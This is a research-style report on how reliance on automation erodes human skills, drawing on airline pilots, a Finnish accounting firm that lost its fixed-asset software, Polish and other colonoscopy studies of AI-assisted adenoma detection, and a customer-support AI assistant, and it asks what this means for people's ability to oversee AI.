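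In a larger study, *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) separated rank from recent practice by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups: captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet type predicted accuracy best, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice was a significantly stronger predictor than total experience or time since flight school. Long-haul and short-haul crews also differ in other ways, such as the aircraft they fly, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of practice. But together with Ebbatson's result, the findings make it hard to believe that long experience alone preserves the skill.

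These findings seem to conflict with the pilots' good hand-flying in the NASA study, probably because the studies measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted large deviations, such as 300 feet of altitude, while the other researchers measured small ones on a precise approach. A pilot can become less precise without becoming unsafe. The larger studies provide little evidence about diagnosis and planning, which matter more than hand-flying for overseeing a machine and appear to fade faster.

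Pilots may not be good judges of how much skill they have left. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. Their average scores ranged from 3.2 for take-offs to 2.4 for holding patterns on a five-point scale where 4 met the official standard, according to a later government audit. Yet 80 percent said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, and they tended to overrate their own skill. An employer that relies on staff to report when they are out of practice may learn this too late.

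### Encouraging practice without measuring it

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent airlines a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, which reported an increase in manual handling errors and warned that continuous use of automation could leave pilots less able to recover quickly from trouble. The alert encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand but did not require them to do so. That July, Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed short of the runway in San Francisco. Investigators found that the crew had misunderstood the automation and failed to monitor their falling airspeed.

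At the request of members of Congress, the DOT Office of Inspector General audited the FAA's oversight. Its report, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), found that, three years after the alert, the FAA could not determine how often pilots flew by hand. FAA officials estimated that automation was in use 90 percent of the time, but nobody had checked this across the industry. Of nine airlines the auditors picked at random, only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Since those two could, the obstacle was probably not technical.

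Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of them restricted it to "low-threat" environments, and its managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. Pilots could also pass proficiency tests without showing much skill at flying by hand, because the tests allowed varying amounts of automation. One examiner said that most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid mistakes while being graded.

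The auditors asked the FAA to develop measures of how well pilots monitor their aircraft, and standards for judging whether they get enough manual practice. The FAA did not accept measures of monitoring as a basis for training. On manual practice, it pointed to a 2013 rule that required airlines to add hand-flown exercises to simulator training by 2019. The exercises include stalls and the loss of reliable airspeed readings, the fault that had given Casner's pilots so much trouble.

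Regulators have been reluctant to require a set amount of hand-flying on ordinary flights. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. That advice is reasonable, because the studies of recent practice do not establish how much is enough. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises that every pilot should be "fully capable" of flying manually, but it is not legally binding. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, also only makes recommendations. It notes that some airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

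EASA is more cautious than the FAA about extensive hand-flying on commercial flights, and practice with passengers on board carries physical risks that simulator practice does not. Ebbatson describes an Airbus crew who chose to fly an approach to East Midlands airport by hand because the weather was fairly good. The pilot could not keep the approach stable, and the aircraft landed heavily and struck its tail on the runway.

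### Rules that require practice

Some practice requirements are binding. Gan and Gan report that a US airline pilot may not serve on a type of aircraft without having made at least three take-offs and landings in it in the past 90 days. The rules for nuclear reactor operators go further. To keep active status, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. One who falls short must complete 40 hours of the work under supervision before returning. Every licensed operator must also take an operating test and practise specified abnormal events each year, on a simulator where necessary.

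The rule ensures that pilots have recently done the parts of the flight where mistakes are most dangerous, but it sets a low minimum. The long-haul captains in Haslbeck and Kirchner's study landed about ten times every 90 days, more than three times the US requirement, and a quarter still strayed outside licensing limits. A pilot can also meet the rule while automation flies nearly everything between take-off and landing. Pilots therefore need other training to maintain navigation and fault diagnosis, the skills that suffered most in the NASA study.

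The rules for reactor operators address diagnosis more directly, because they require people to rehearse abnormal events as well as work a minimum number of hours. The supervised return also covers people who hold a licence but are out of practice. Even so, an operator may spend most of a quiet shift monitoring, and rehearsing known events may not prepare anyone for an unknown one. None of the evidence that Gan and Gan review isolates the effect of the amount of practice on how well people later detect errors by themselves. The rules are a sensible response to the evidence on fading skills, but nobody has shown that these minimums are sufficient. A later section discusses how to calculate a sufficient minimum.

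Aviation also shows why a loss of individual skill need not make the system less safe. The FAA, EASA and the auditors all credit automation with making flying safer. A pilot who flies less precisely by hand, in an aircraft that rarely requires it, may still make for a safer flight than a pilot with better manual skills in an older aircraft. The danger is mostly in the rare flights where automation fails, which the practice rules are meant to protect.

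### What most office work lacks

Simulators are the most obvious advantage pilots and reactor operators have, but probably not the hardest to copy. A law firm could plant errors in old contracts and ask its staff to find them without AI, at far less cost than a flight simulator. Bainbridge noted that even a primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process. Choosing realistic errors and agreeing on the right answers would be harder. An approach to a runway has a defined path, so a computer can measure each deviation. When two examiners independently rated some of the flights in Ebbatson's study, they almost always agreed on which pilots were weak. Two senior lawyers might disagree more often about whether a clause is adequate.

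Regulators enforce these rules through licensing. An airline cannot roster a pilot who has missed the required landings, and its US competitors face the same rule, so it gains no advantage by cutting that practice. Many office workers need no licence, and those who do can usually keep it without having done any particular task unaided in the past three months. So a firm that pays for unaided practice may lose business to one that doesn't. The EU AI Act requires certain overseers of AI to be competent but does not specify how they should stay competent.

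Accidents have also helped the aviation industry notice the problem. A crash leads to a public investigation, which can identify poor monitoring or poor hand-flying as a cause. The FAA also drew on records of ordinary flights for its 2013 alert. In an office, a missing contract clause may cause no trouble for years, and a wrongly rejected application may never come to light. An employer that hears no complaints can easily and wrongly conclude that its reviewers are still good at their jobs.

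Finally, aviation has public bodies with their own expertise. NASA ran its study in its own simulator, and Casner, the study's lead researcher, held an airline pilot's certificate. Even so, FAA inspectors told the auditors that they did not know how to assess a pilot's monitoring beyond listening to what the crew said aloud. The auditors could find this gap because the FAA had a duty to ensure that pilots stayed proficient. For most office work, no public body has a comparable duty to check whether people can still do the job without the software.

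## An accounting firm after its software was withdrawn

Few employers test whether their staff could still do a job without the software. One accounting firm in Finland found out by accident in 2015, when its managers withdrew a program that had worked almost flawlessly and its accountants struggled to do the work by hand. The program followed fixed rules and used no AI. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by the same team, developed it into a general account of lost skill. The case bears on all four links of the argument, but it shows how losses add up, the fourth link, only within one firm.

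### What the software did

The firm, which the researchers call AccComp, had nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units kept the books of other companies. This included accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and vehicles. A company spreads the cost of each asset over several years, which is called depreciation, and the depreciation in its accounts can differ from what it reports for tax.

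Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000 and writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts. For tax, it writes off €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second. After two years, the machine's value in the accounts is €23,750 higher than its value for tax. An accountant has to track such differences for every asset, because a mismatch that builds up over several years is hard to trace. The law changes often and the tax office gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn much of this work by doing it.

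With the software, the accountants only had to enter each asset's price and depreciation method. The software calculated the depreciation for both purposes, kept track of the differences and produced a report laid out like the tax office's form. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. Mary, one of the accountants (all names are pseudonyms), pasted these into replies without thinking much about them.

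In their first article, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues wrote that the firm had used the software for over a decade, and Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* repeated this in 2026. The longer 2023 article gives seven years, from 2008 to 2015. These dates are probably more reliable because the article also describes in detail how the firm introduced the software.

### The task nobody knew about

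Senior managers withdrew the software because they wanted the whole company to use one accounting system. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to use spreadsheets. They found that they no longer knew how to calculate and report depreciation in some cases, or how to find the right figures for a tax report. These tasks all belonged to one process, and the researchers do not suggest the accountants had forgotten accounting in general.

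The most serious gap was a task the accountants did not know existed. The old software had automatically allocated the differences between the two sets of depreciation figures to the relevant assets. While planning the new system, managers had decided to leave out what they called a "luxury feature", without realising that it performed this task. The accountants could not correct them. Amy, another accountant, said "we kind of didn't even know" that the software did it.

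Some months after the change, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets did not match, and one client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The firm had to hire consultants from the old software's vendor, who traced the differences and corrected the reports. An accountant thought the firm would have faced sanctions without their help.

Amy and a more senior colleague, Sue, were both struggling in 2016, but for different reasons. Sue had done the work by hand before 2008 and had since lost some of the skill. Amy had joined at about the time the software arrived and had never fully learned the skill. A manager who did not know their histories could not have told Sue's deskilling from Amy's never-skilling.

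The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people between November 2016 and September 2020. Thirteen worked at the firm, two at the vendor and one at the national association of accounting firms. The researchers were asking about automation in general when three accountants happened to mention the problem. In the follow-up interviews, they used the phrase "skill erosion" only if the interviewee used it first, which reduced the risk of suggesting the answer.

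Only four of the interviewees had experienced the software's withdrawal themselves, and nobody had tested their skills before or after it. The accountants also wanted their automation back, so they had a reason to stress how hard the work had become. The missing allocations are firmer evidence because outsiders noticed the mismatches.

### How reliance feeds on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss using system dynamics, a method that represents causes and effects as loops. They start from what the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden", a pattern in which a quick remedy weakens a slower but more lasting one. For example, a tired person may drink coffee instead of sleeping properly, and come to need more coffee. At the firm, the burden was the difficulty of fixed-asset accounting. The accountants could reduce it by mastering the work, which took a long time,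 or by leaving it to the software, which helped immediately.

The first loop concerns individual workers:

1. The accountants rely on the software, and nothing seems to go wrong.
2. They become complacent. They pay less attention to what the software is doing, to changes in tax law, and to whether the reports are correct.
3. Without this attention, experienced accountants forget what they knew and newer ones do not learn it.
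4. The work becomes harder for them to do or understand unaided, so they rely on the software more.

The managers' decisions created a second feedback loop. Relying on the software saved time, so the unit could do more with the same staff. Managers saw this benefit and no harm, so they had little reason to spend money on maintaining skills. They had made one accountant the "key user", who attended outside training and was supposed to teach the others. The rest could skip the outside training, and nobody assessed what they knew. Amy remembered tuning out during internal sessions because the software would handle any changes in the law. The key user left soon after the firm withdrew the software, and the unit lost much of its remaining knowledge.

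The software also had a help function that showed how it handled each item, but the accountants rarely used it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that the function may even have increased the accountants' reliance on the software, because it reassured them that an explanation was available if they needed one. This is a reason for caution about the hope that explanations will make AI systems easier to oversee.

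The fourth step of the first loop is the least certain. People who haven't noticed they are losing a skill won't feel the work getting harder, so it isn't obvious why they would rely on the software more. The most likely reason is that an accountant who no longer understands how a report is put together will find it harder to check, and will be more tempted to send it off unread.

The loops are a plausible interpretation of the interviews, but the researchers constructed them after they knew the outcome. Interviews cannot establish how strong each effect was or how quickly the skills faded. Four professionals at two other accounting companies found the model convincing, which suggests that the pattern is familiar in the industry but does not confirm each causal link. The loops can also be restrained. The researchers note that people can rely heavily on automation and still examine its work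 closely, and that outside pressure, such as strict professional standards, can make an employer maintain skills even when it sees no immediate benefit. A later section covers mathematical models that can show when such a loop stabilizes and when it escalates.

### Why nobody noticed while the software worked

Managers and accountants judged the work by its results, which were good. Neither the tax office nor the auditors complained about the reports. But the accountants and the software produced these results together, and an accountant would have sent the tax office the same report whether they understood every figure or none of them.

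The software also made gaps in the accountants' knowledge less likely to be noticed. Before 2008, the tax office often queried errors and unclear entries, and an accountant who could not answer would have had to find out. Afterwards it sent few queries, and the software supplied many of the answers. Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, said in an interview for *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating impact on businesses* (Athow, 2025) that the system was in a way "too perfect". A program that failed every few months would have caused more trouble, but it would also have forced the accountants to keep checking it.

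People are also poor at noticing this kind of loss in themselves. Airline pilots tended to overrate their manual flying, as the previous section described. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites a study in which students who had practised with unrestricted access to a large language model later did worse in an exam without it, and did not realise that they had.

Something similar may be happening with AI in hospitals. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 professionals for a year after a hospital system began using AI to plan radiotherapy. Planning became 15 percent faster, a standard measure of the radiation doses improved, and the staff reported more confidence. But after a few months some began saying things like "My intuition is rusting", and one specialist admitted to approving plans too quickly. Unlike the accountants, these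 specialists suspected a problem while the tool was still in use, even though the hospital's usual measures showed only improvement.

Ehsan and colleagues relied on interviews, workshops and sessions in which clinicians thought aloud as they worked. These methods can reveal a worry that performance figures miss, but they can't show how much skill anyone has lost. Approving plans too quickly could also reflect automation bias rather than lost skill. Only a test without the tool could distinguish the two, and researchers have measured unaided work among physicians performing colonoscopies.

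### How the firm relearned the work

Withdrawing the software did not bring the accountants' skill back, and *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) cites the case to make this point. The accountants had to reconstruct the process. They could still open old client records in an offline version of the software, and they copied its forms into Excel to work out how it had reached its figures. They also studied its manual and the tax law, asked colleagues in other departments, and solved example cases together in workshops.

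Managers now made training compulsory, sent the accountants on courses run by the chamber of commerce, and had them write their own manuals. They also told the team to try solving problems among themselves before turning to the team leader. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The burden fell unevenly, however. Sue, who had mostly done general accounting, now worked mostly on fixed assets and disliked the switch.

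The accountants had asked for the automatic functions back, but managers refused at first because they thought the knowledge should lie with the staff rather than an IT system. Later the firm tried to automate some repetitive steps again. John, the team leader, had found the transition "excruciating", but he told the researchers that the regained knowledge was valuable because someone without it would not be alarmed by a wrong figure.

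This recovery depended in part on the old software's rules, which the accountants could partly reconstruct from its forms. By contrast, nobody can fully trace how a large AI model reaches an answer, though such a model could tutor someone relearning the tax rules. The accountants' experience with the old software's explanations suggests that people may not use such help until they have to do the work themselves.

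### Whether the loss mattered for oversight

The accountants' loss of skill might never have caused any harm if managers had kept the software. The accountants described it as reliable throughout, and the errors that alarmed clients appeared only after it was withdrawn. In *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024), Rinta-Kahila reports that the accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks complacency caught the team off guard.

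But the accountants were also supposed to oversee the software. They were legally responsible for the tax reports, and serious misconduct could in extreme cases lead to prison. While the software was in use, they sent reports to the tax office without examining them. They later failed to notice that the allocations were missing from their own balance sheets. This was an unplanned test of whether they could have found a software error, because a fault that stopped the software from allocating the differences would have left the same gap. The error they missed was an omission, like the lawyer's missing indemnity clause in the first section, and they might still have caught a mistyped price.

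When one person has a gap in their knowledge, a colleague can often fill it. But these accountants had all left the same step to the same software, so asking a colleague would not have helped. Tests of individual pilots or students cannot show this kind of shared gap. Some knowledge did remain in the firm. Carol, who headed the unit, was highly skilled in fixed assets, and was surprised when an accountant explained some figures by saying that they came from the software's report. But she did not prepare the reports, and the error still reached clients. GE's plant in Lynn had a similar problem at night, when the people who could correct a program were not at the machines.

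Outside the firm, clients and the tax office noticed the mismatch, the vendor's consultants repaired it, and the chamber of commerce could still teach the subject. Because of these safeguards, the team's loss did not become a loss for society, so the fourth link of the argument did not hold in this case.

The firm still relied on the vendor for knowledge it needed to check the vendor's product. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues warn that a firm in this position loses control over its operations and gives its supplier more bargaining power. If the software had been at fault, the firm would probably have had to ask the vendor to investigate. Accountants elsewhere who still did the work by hand could have given a second opinion, but there would be fewer of them if most firms bought the same software. One case can't show how common this is. Other cases are hard to find because organisations are usually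 reluctant to let researchers study their failures, as Penttinen told Athow.

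## Colonoscopy in Poland: detection without the AI aid

Nobody tested the Finnish accountants before their software arrived, so the size of their loss is unknown. Better records exist for doctors who perform colonoscopies, because clinics count what the doctors find. In late 2021, four clinics in Poland began using AI on some days and not on others, so researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after the AI arrived. The case mainly tests the argument's second link, between practice and checking skill. It also bears on the first, because the doctors kept much of their practice, and on the third, because someone has to notice what the AI misses.

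### What the doctors look for

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large intestine, then inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing it. The aim is often to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Many are a few millimetres across. The AI analyses the video as the doctor works and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth. The doctor then decides whether it is one.

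The usual measure of this work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It is a rough measure, because a doctor who finds one adenoma and misses three scores the same as one who finds all four, and a low rate can mean either a poor search or healthier patients. But patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards.

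### The fall in unaided detection

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Their clinics had joined a trial of AI in cancer screening. After installation, the equipment switched the AI on or off automatically according to the date. The researchers looked at diagnostic examinations, which exclude routine screening, from roughly three months before and three months after installation. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the AI.

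| Period | AI | Examinations | Examinations with an adenoma | Rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before installation | None | 795 | 226 | 284 |
| After installation | Off | 648 | 145 | 224 |
| After installation | On | 734 | 186 | 253 |

In colonoscopies done without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examinations, a drop of about a fifth. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 16 to 105 fewer, so the true fall could be small or very large. After adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms, Budzyń and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.69, meaning that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower. The unadjusted odds ratio was 0.70, so the adjustments made almost no difference.

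The study showed no such loss for the most dangerous growths. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 after, and six cancers before and eight after. These growths are rare, so the study could easily have missed a moderate decline.

### Whether the AI caused it

Because AI use was switched by date, it is fairly safe to compare AI days with non-AI days in the same months. The switching does not make the comparison with earlier months safer, because other things were different then. The later patients included more men (45 percent instead of 38), which should have raised the detection rate, but their median age was three years lower, which should have reduced it. For more than a third of patients, the records lacked the reason for the examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology,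 thinks some differences between the groups probably remain after the adjustments, and finds it unclear whether the trial randomly assigned all the later patients examined without AI.

Workload changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that doctors may have found less simply because they were tired or hurried. Their total workload may have risen much less than these figures imply, since the screening examinations had stopped. But Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera,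 so they could not check whether anyone was rushing.

Detection with the AI switched on was also puzzlingly low. In randomised trials, AI usually raises detection by several percentage points, yet these doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the autumn. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors' own searching had deteriorated so much that the AI made up only part of the loss. A simpler explanation is that the patients who came in after January had fewer adenomas to find, which would have lowered the rate both with and without AI.

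The fall was also uneven, and it was largest at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates. This could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the doctors would have found an adenoma in about 40 more of the later patients, and the women account for about two-thirds of that shortfall. Nothing in the study suggests why their sex would matter, and it is more likely that a few doctors with an exceptionally good autumn had a large influence on the result. Even so, the rate fell at all four clinics, and only four endoscopists improved.

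### Lost skill or less effort

Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may still have been as skilled as before. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose much skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. They had also kept practising without AI, in nearly half of their diagnostic examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. According to The Hospitalist, the lead researchers described the fall as "a genuine change in behavior".

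Two experiments they cite fit this explanation. In one, people's eyes moved less across the screen during a colonoscopy when AI was marking growths. In the other, readers of breast scans detected less when they expected help from a computer. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI to draw a box around a growth might keep looking at the middle of the screen when the AI is off. This differs from automation bias, because there is no AI output to accept. It also differs from deskilling, because a reminder to search the whole screen might be enough to correct it, whereas a doctor who could no longer recognise a flat adenoma would need retraining.

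Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation in a letter to the journal under the same title as the study. They call the change "skill reallocation" and suggest that doctors who leave some of the spotting to the AI may pay more attention to exposing the whole lining and deciding which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else, so the idea is untested. In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as generating hypotheses and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

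### Results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such a trial, though without random assignment. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it and after giving it up. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. None of these changes was statistically significant. Three of the six found such growths more often after giving up AI than before using it, and the other three found them less often.

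This result counts against a lasting loss of skill, but it does not directly contradict the Polish result. The Polish doctors were switching between AI and no AI from day to day, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. The AI also gave the experienced Norwegians no measurable benefit while they used it, so they may never have relied on it. The study left out growths under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding them. The confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, so a moderate loss remains possible.

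In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed one hospital for three years in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025). Half of its examination rooms had AI, and the doctors worked in rooms with and without it. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates seemed to improve. Over three years, doctors can also get better for other reasons, which could hide some loss of skill from using AI.

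Two Oxford researchers, Henry and East, point out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) that the Japanese figures also show more large adenomas and more cancers found in the rooms without AI. They suggest that the boxes may distract doctors with trivial growths. The *Reply to Henry and East* reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. It argues that differences between the patients are a likelier cause, because these cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, large enough for doctors to see without AI. That seems right, but the exchange shows a weakness in the detection rate, which can rise because doctors are finding more growths that would never have done harm.

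### Why a hospital might accept the loss

Hospitals care about what their doctors find with the AI working, because that is the situation on ordinary days. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, by Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, summarises a review of 44 randomised trials that found an average detection rate of 44.7 percent with AI and 36.7 percent without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that such trials exaggerate the benefit, because doctors in the comparison groups may have become worse at detection through using AI at other times.

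A large American study mostly avoids that problem. The Veterans Health Administration (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, gave AI to a randomly chosen set of hospitals first. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports that detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at 42 hospitals with the devices and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at 97 still waiting for them. The difference between the two changes is 4.9 percentage points.

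Suppose a hospital finds adenomas in 49 more patients per 1,000 than before it adopted the AI when the AI is on and, as in Poland, in 60 fewer when it is off. If the AI is unavailable for one examination in a hundred, the hospital still finds adenomas in about 48 more patients per 1,000 overall. The AI would have to be off for about 45 percent of examinations before the losses cancelled out the gains. This is only a rough estimate because the figures come from different countries and patients, but it shows why a hospital could accept the Polish study's findings and still buy the AI. The VA has bought it for all of its roughly 155 endoscopy units, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

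The benefit to patients is less certain than the gain in detection. Bretthauer and colleagues cite a model in which AI prevents 11 cancers and two deaths per 10,000 patients over ten years, but the margins of error also allow for no benefit. In the same model, 635 more patients per 10,000 need follow-up colonoscopies. Their panel, convened by the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, voted 13 to six to recommend AI for screening and follow-up examinations, and called the recommendation weak. No randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, according to a September 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

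Two surveys measured clinicians' attitudes toward AI but not their skills. In a survey of US health-care workers reported by Scientific American, 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. Worry was less common among the VA's endoscopists. Of the 124 who answered a survey, a quarter worried about over-reliance and nearly 78 percent liked using the AI.

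### Trainees who start with AI

Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling because, unlike the Polish doctors, a trainee who has always worked with AI has no earlier record for comparison. With the AI on, the trainee's detection rate may look normal or even impressive. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* reports a warning, from an editorial published with the VA study, that AI could be a crutch that hides a lack of skill until the AI is removed. Even then, a supervisor may blame a poor result on inexperience.

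To detect never-skilling, researchers would need to compare these trainees with others who learned without AI, at the same stage and with similar patients. That comparison becomes harder as more hospitals adopt AI, because fewer trainees learn without it.

The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian study found growths in 31.9 percent of examinations before AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent after it. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients, the first and last figures were practically the same, even though the phases were about 17 months apart on average. AI may have kept these doctors from improving, or they may have had little left to learn, since an earlier study found that trainees' detection rates levelled off after about 300 colonoscopies. We cannot tell which without a comparison group that trained for the same 17 months and never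 used AI. All seven had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so none had learned the basics with AI.

The most direct evidence so far is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. But the study included only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference.

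Trainees are unlikely to notice the problem. *AI as Teammate* cites a study in which at least 95 percent of 157 first-year medical students overestimated how well they had done with simulated patients. It also describes an experiment on mis-skilling, in which medical students who read misleading AI explanations made worse diagnoses than students who read none. Their confidence also no longer matched their accuracy. Novice programmers can also complete a task with AI and learn little from it, as a later section describes.

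### How a doctor's own findings expose the AI's misses

When the AI draws a box around something harmless, the doctor can see the mistake at once, or a laboratory can find it after the doctor removes the tissue. If the AI misses an adenoma, no box appears, and unless a doctor finds the adenoma unaided, the first sign may be a cancer years later.

Suppose a group of patients has 100 adenomas and the AI marks 80 of them. A doctor who searches independently and finds 60 percent of all adenomas will catch 12 of the 20 the AI missed. If the doctor's detection rate falls to 30 percent, the doctor will catch only six, and the number nobody finds will rise from eight to 14. The doctor's corrections will also fall by half, which could mislead the hospital's safety officers in the way the first section described.

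The hospital could still measure the AI correctly by calculating what share of the adenomas the doctor found independently the AI had also marked. The stronger doctor finds 60, of which the AI marked 48, and the weaker one finds 30, of which it marked 24. Both results put the AI's detection rate at 80 percent, though the smaller sample gives a less precise estimate. A less skilled doctor can therefore still help to measure an AI's errors. However, the method works only if the doctor searches without seeing the AI's boxes, and if the doctor and the AI do not tend to miss the same growths.

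Serrated lesions, another type of growth that can lead to cancer, may not meet the second condition. They look different from ordinary adenomas and take more effort to spot. The VA found no improvement in their detection with AI, and Budzyń and colleagues did not count them in their detection rate. In their reply to the letters, they accept that the loss of unaided detection could be greater for these lesions. If doctors search less carefully because the AI is good at finding adenomas, they may miss more serrated lesions. A hospital that tracks only adenomas would still see its results improve. Because the VA's hospitals bought the AI together, many of their doctors could start missing these lesions at the same time.

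Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular periods with the AI off, much like the practice rules for pilots. The automatic switching in the Polish clinics did both. The drawback is that doctors may miss more adenomas in the patients they examine without AI. If the VA's figures hold elsewhere, turning the AI off for one examination in 20 would mean finding adenomas in two or three fewer patients per 1,000, or even fewer patients if the doctors' unaided detection had already declined. Testing doctors on recorded examinations would avoid this risk, but it would not test how they steer the camera, which is a large part of a good search.

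## Customer support: what novices learn and where experts' knowledge goes

The colonoscopy studies left open whether people can learn a job properly while AI helps them do it. A large study of customer support suggests that beginners can. It mainly tests the argument's first link, because an assistant that shows people how to do the work may add practice instead of removing it. An experiment with school pupils tests the second link, between practice and unaided skill. Customer support is also relevant to the fourth link, because the assistant's suggestions came from the best agents' work, and their know-how became part of another company's product.

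### An assistant trained on the best agents' chats

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied agents who answer technical questions by text chat for a large US software company. Most of the agents work in the Philippines. The customers are small businesses with problems such as a payroll error or a lost password, and a chat lasts about 40 minutes. An outside AI company supplied an assistant built on an OpenAI GPT model. During the chat, the assistant suggests replies and links to technical documents, and the agent can use, edit or ignore each suggestion.

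The AI company trained the assistant on past chats and records of how long each took and whether the agent solved the problem. It also labeled the chats of top performers, so that the assistant's suggestions would reflect habits those agents might find hard to explain, such as how to calm an angry customer.

Most of the rollout happened between autumn 2020 and early 2021. The software company had a limited budget, and only two people ran the training sessions, so agents in the same team started at different times. This let the researchers compare agents who had the assistant with colleagues who did not. Their data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 received the assistant. Managers chose who went first, which could bias the comparison, but an earlier pilot that assigned about 50 agents at random gave similar results.

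Agents with the assistant solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth solved 36 percent more. The most skilled fifth solved no more than before, and their success rate and customer ratings fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised experiment in customer service at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, also found that customer ratings improved most for the lowest-rated agents, but it did not examine long-run learning.

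### When the assistant stopped working

A new agent who works faster with the assistant may have learned something or may just be pasting in its suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could investigate this because the assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours. An engineer caused one outage in September 2020 by crashing the assistant while testing how much traffic it could handle. If the agents had only been copying, their chats should have gone back to their old length during the outages.

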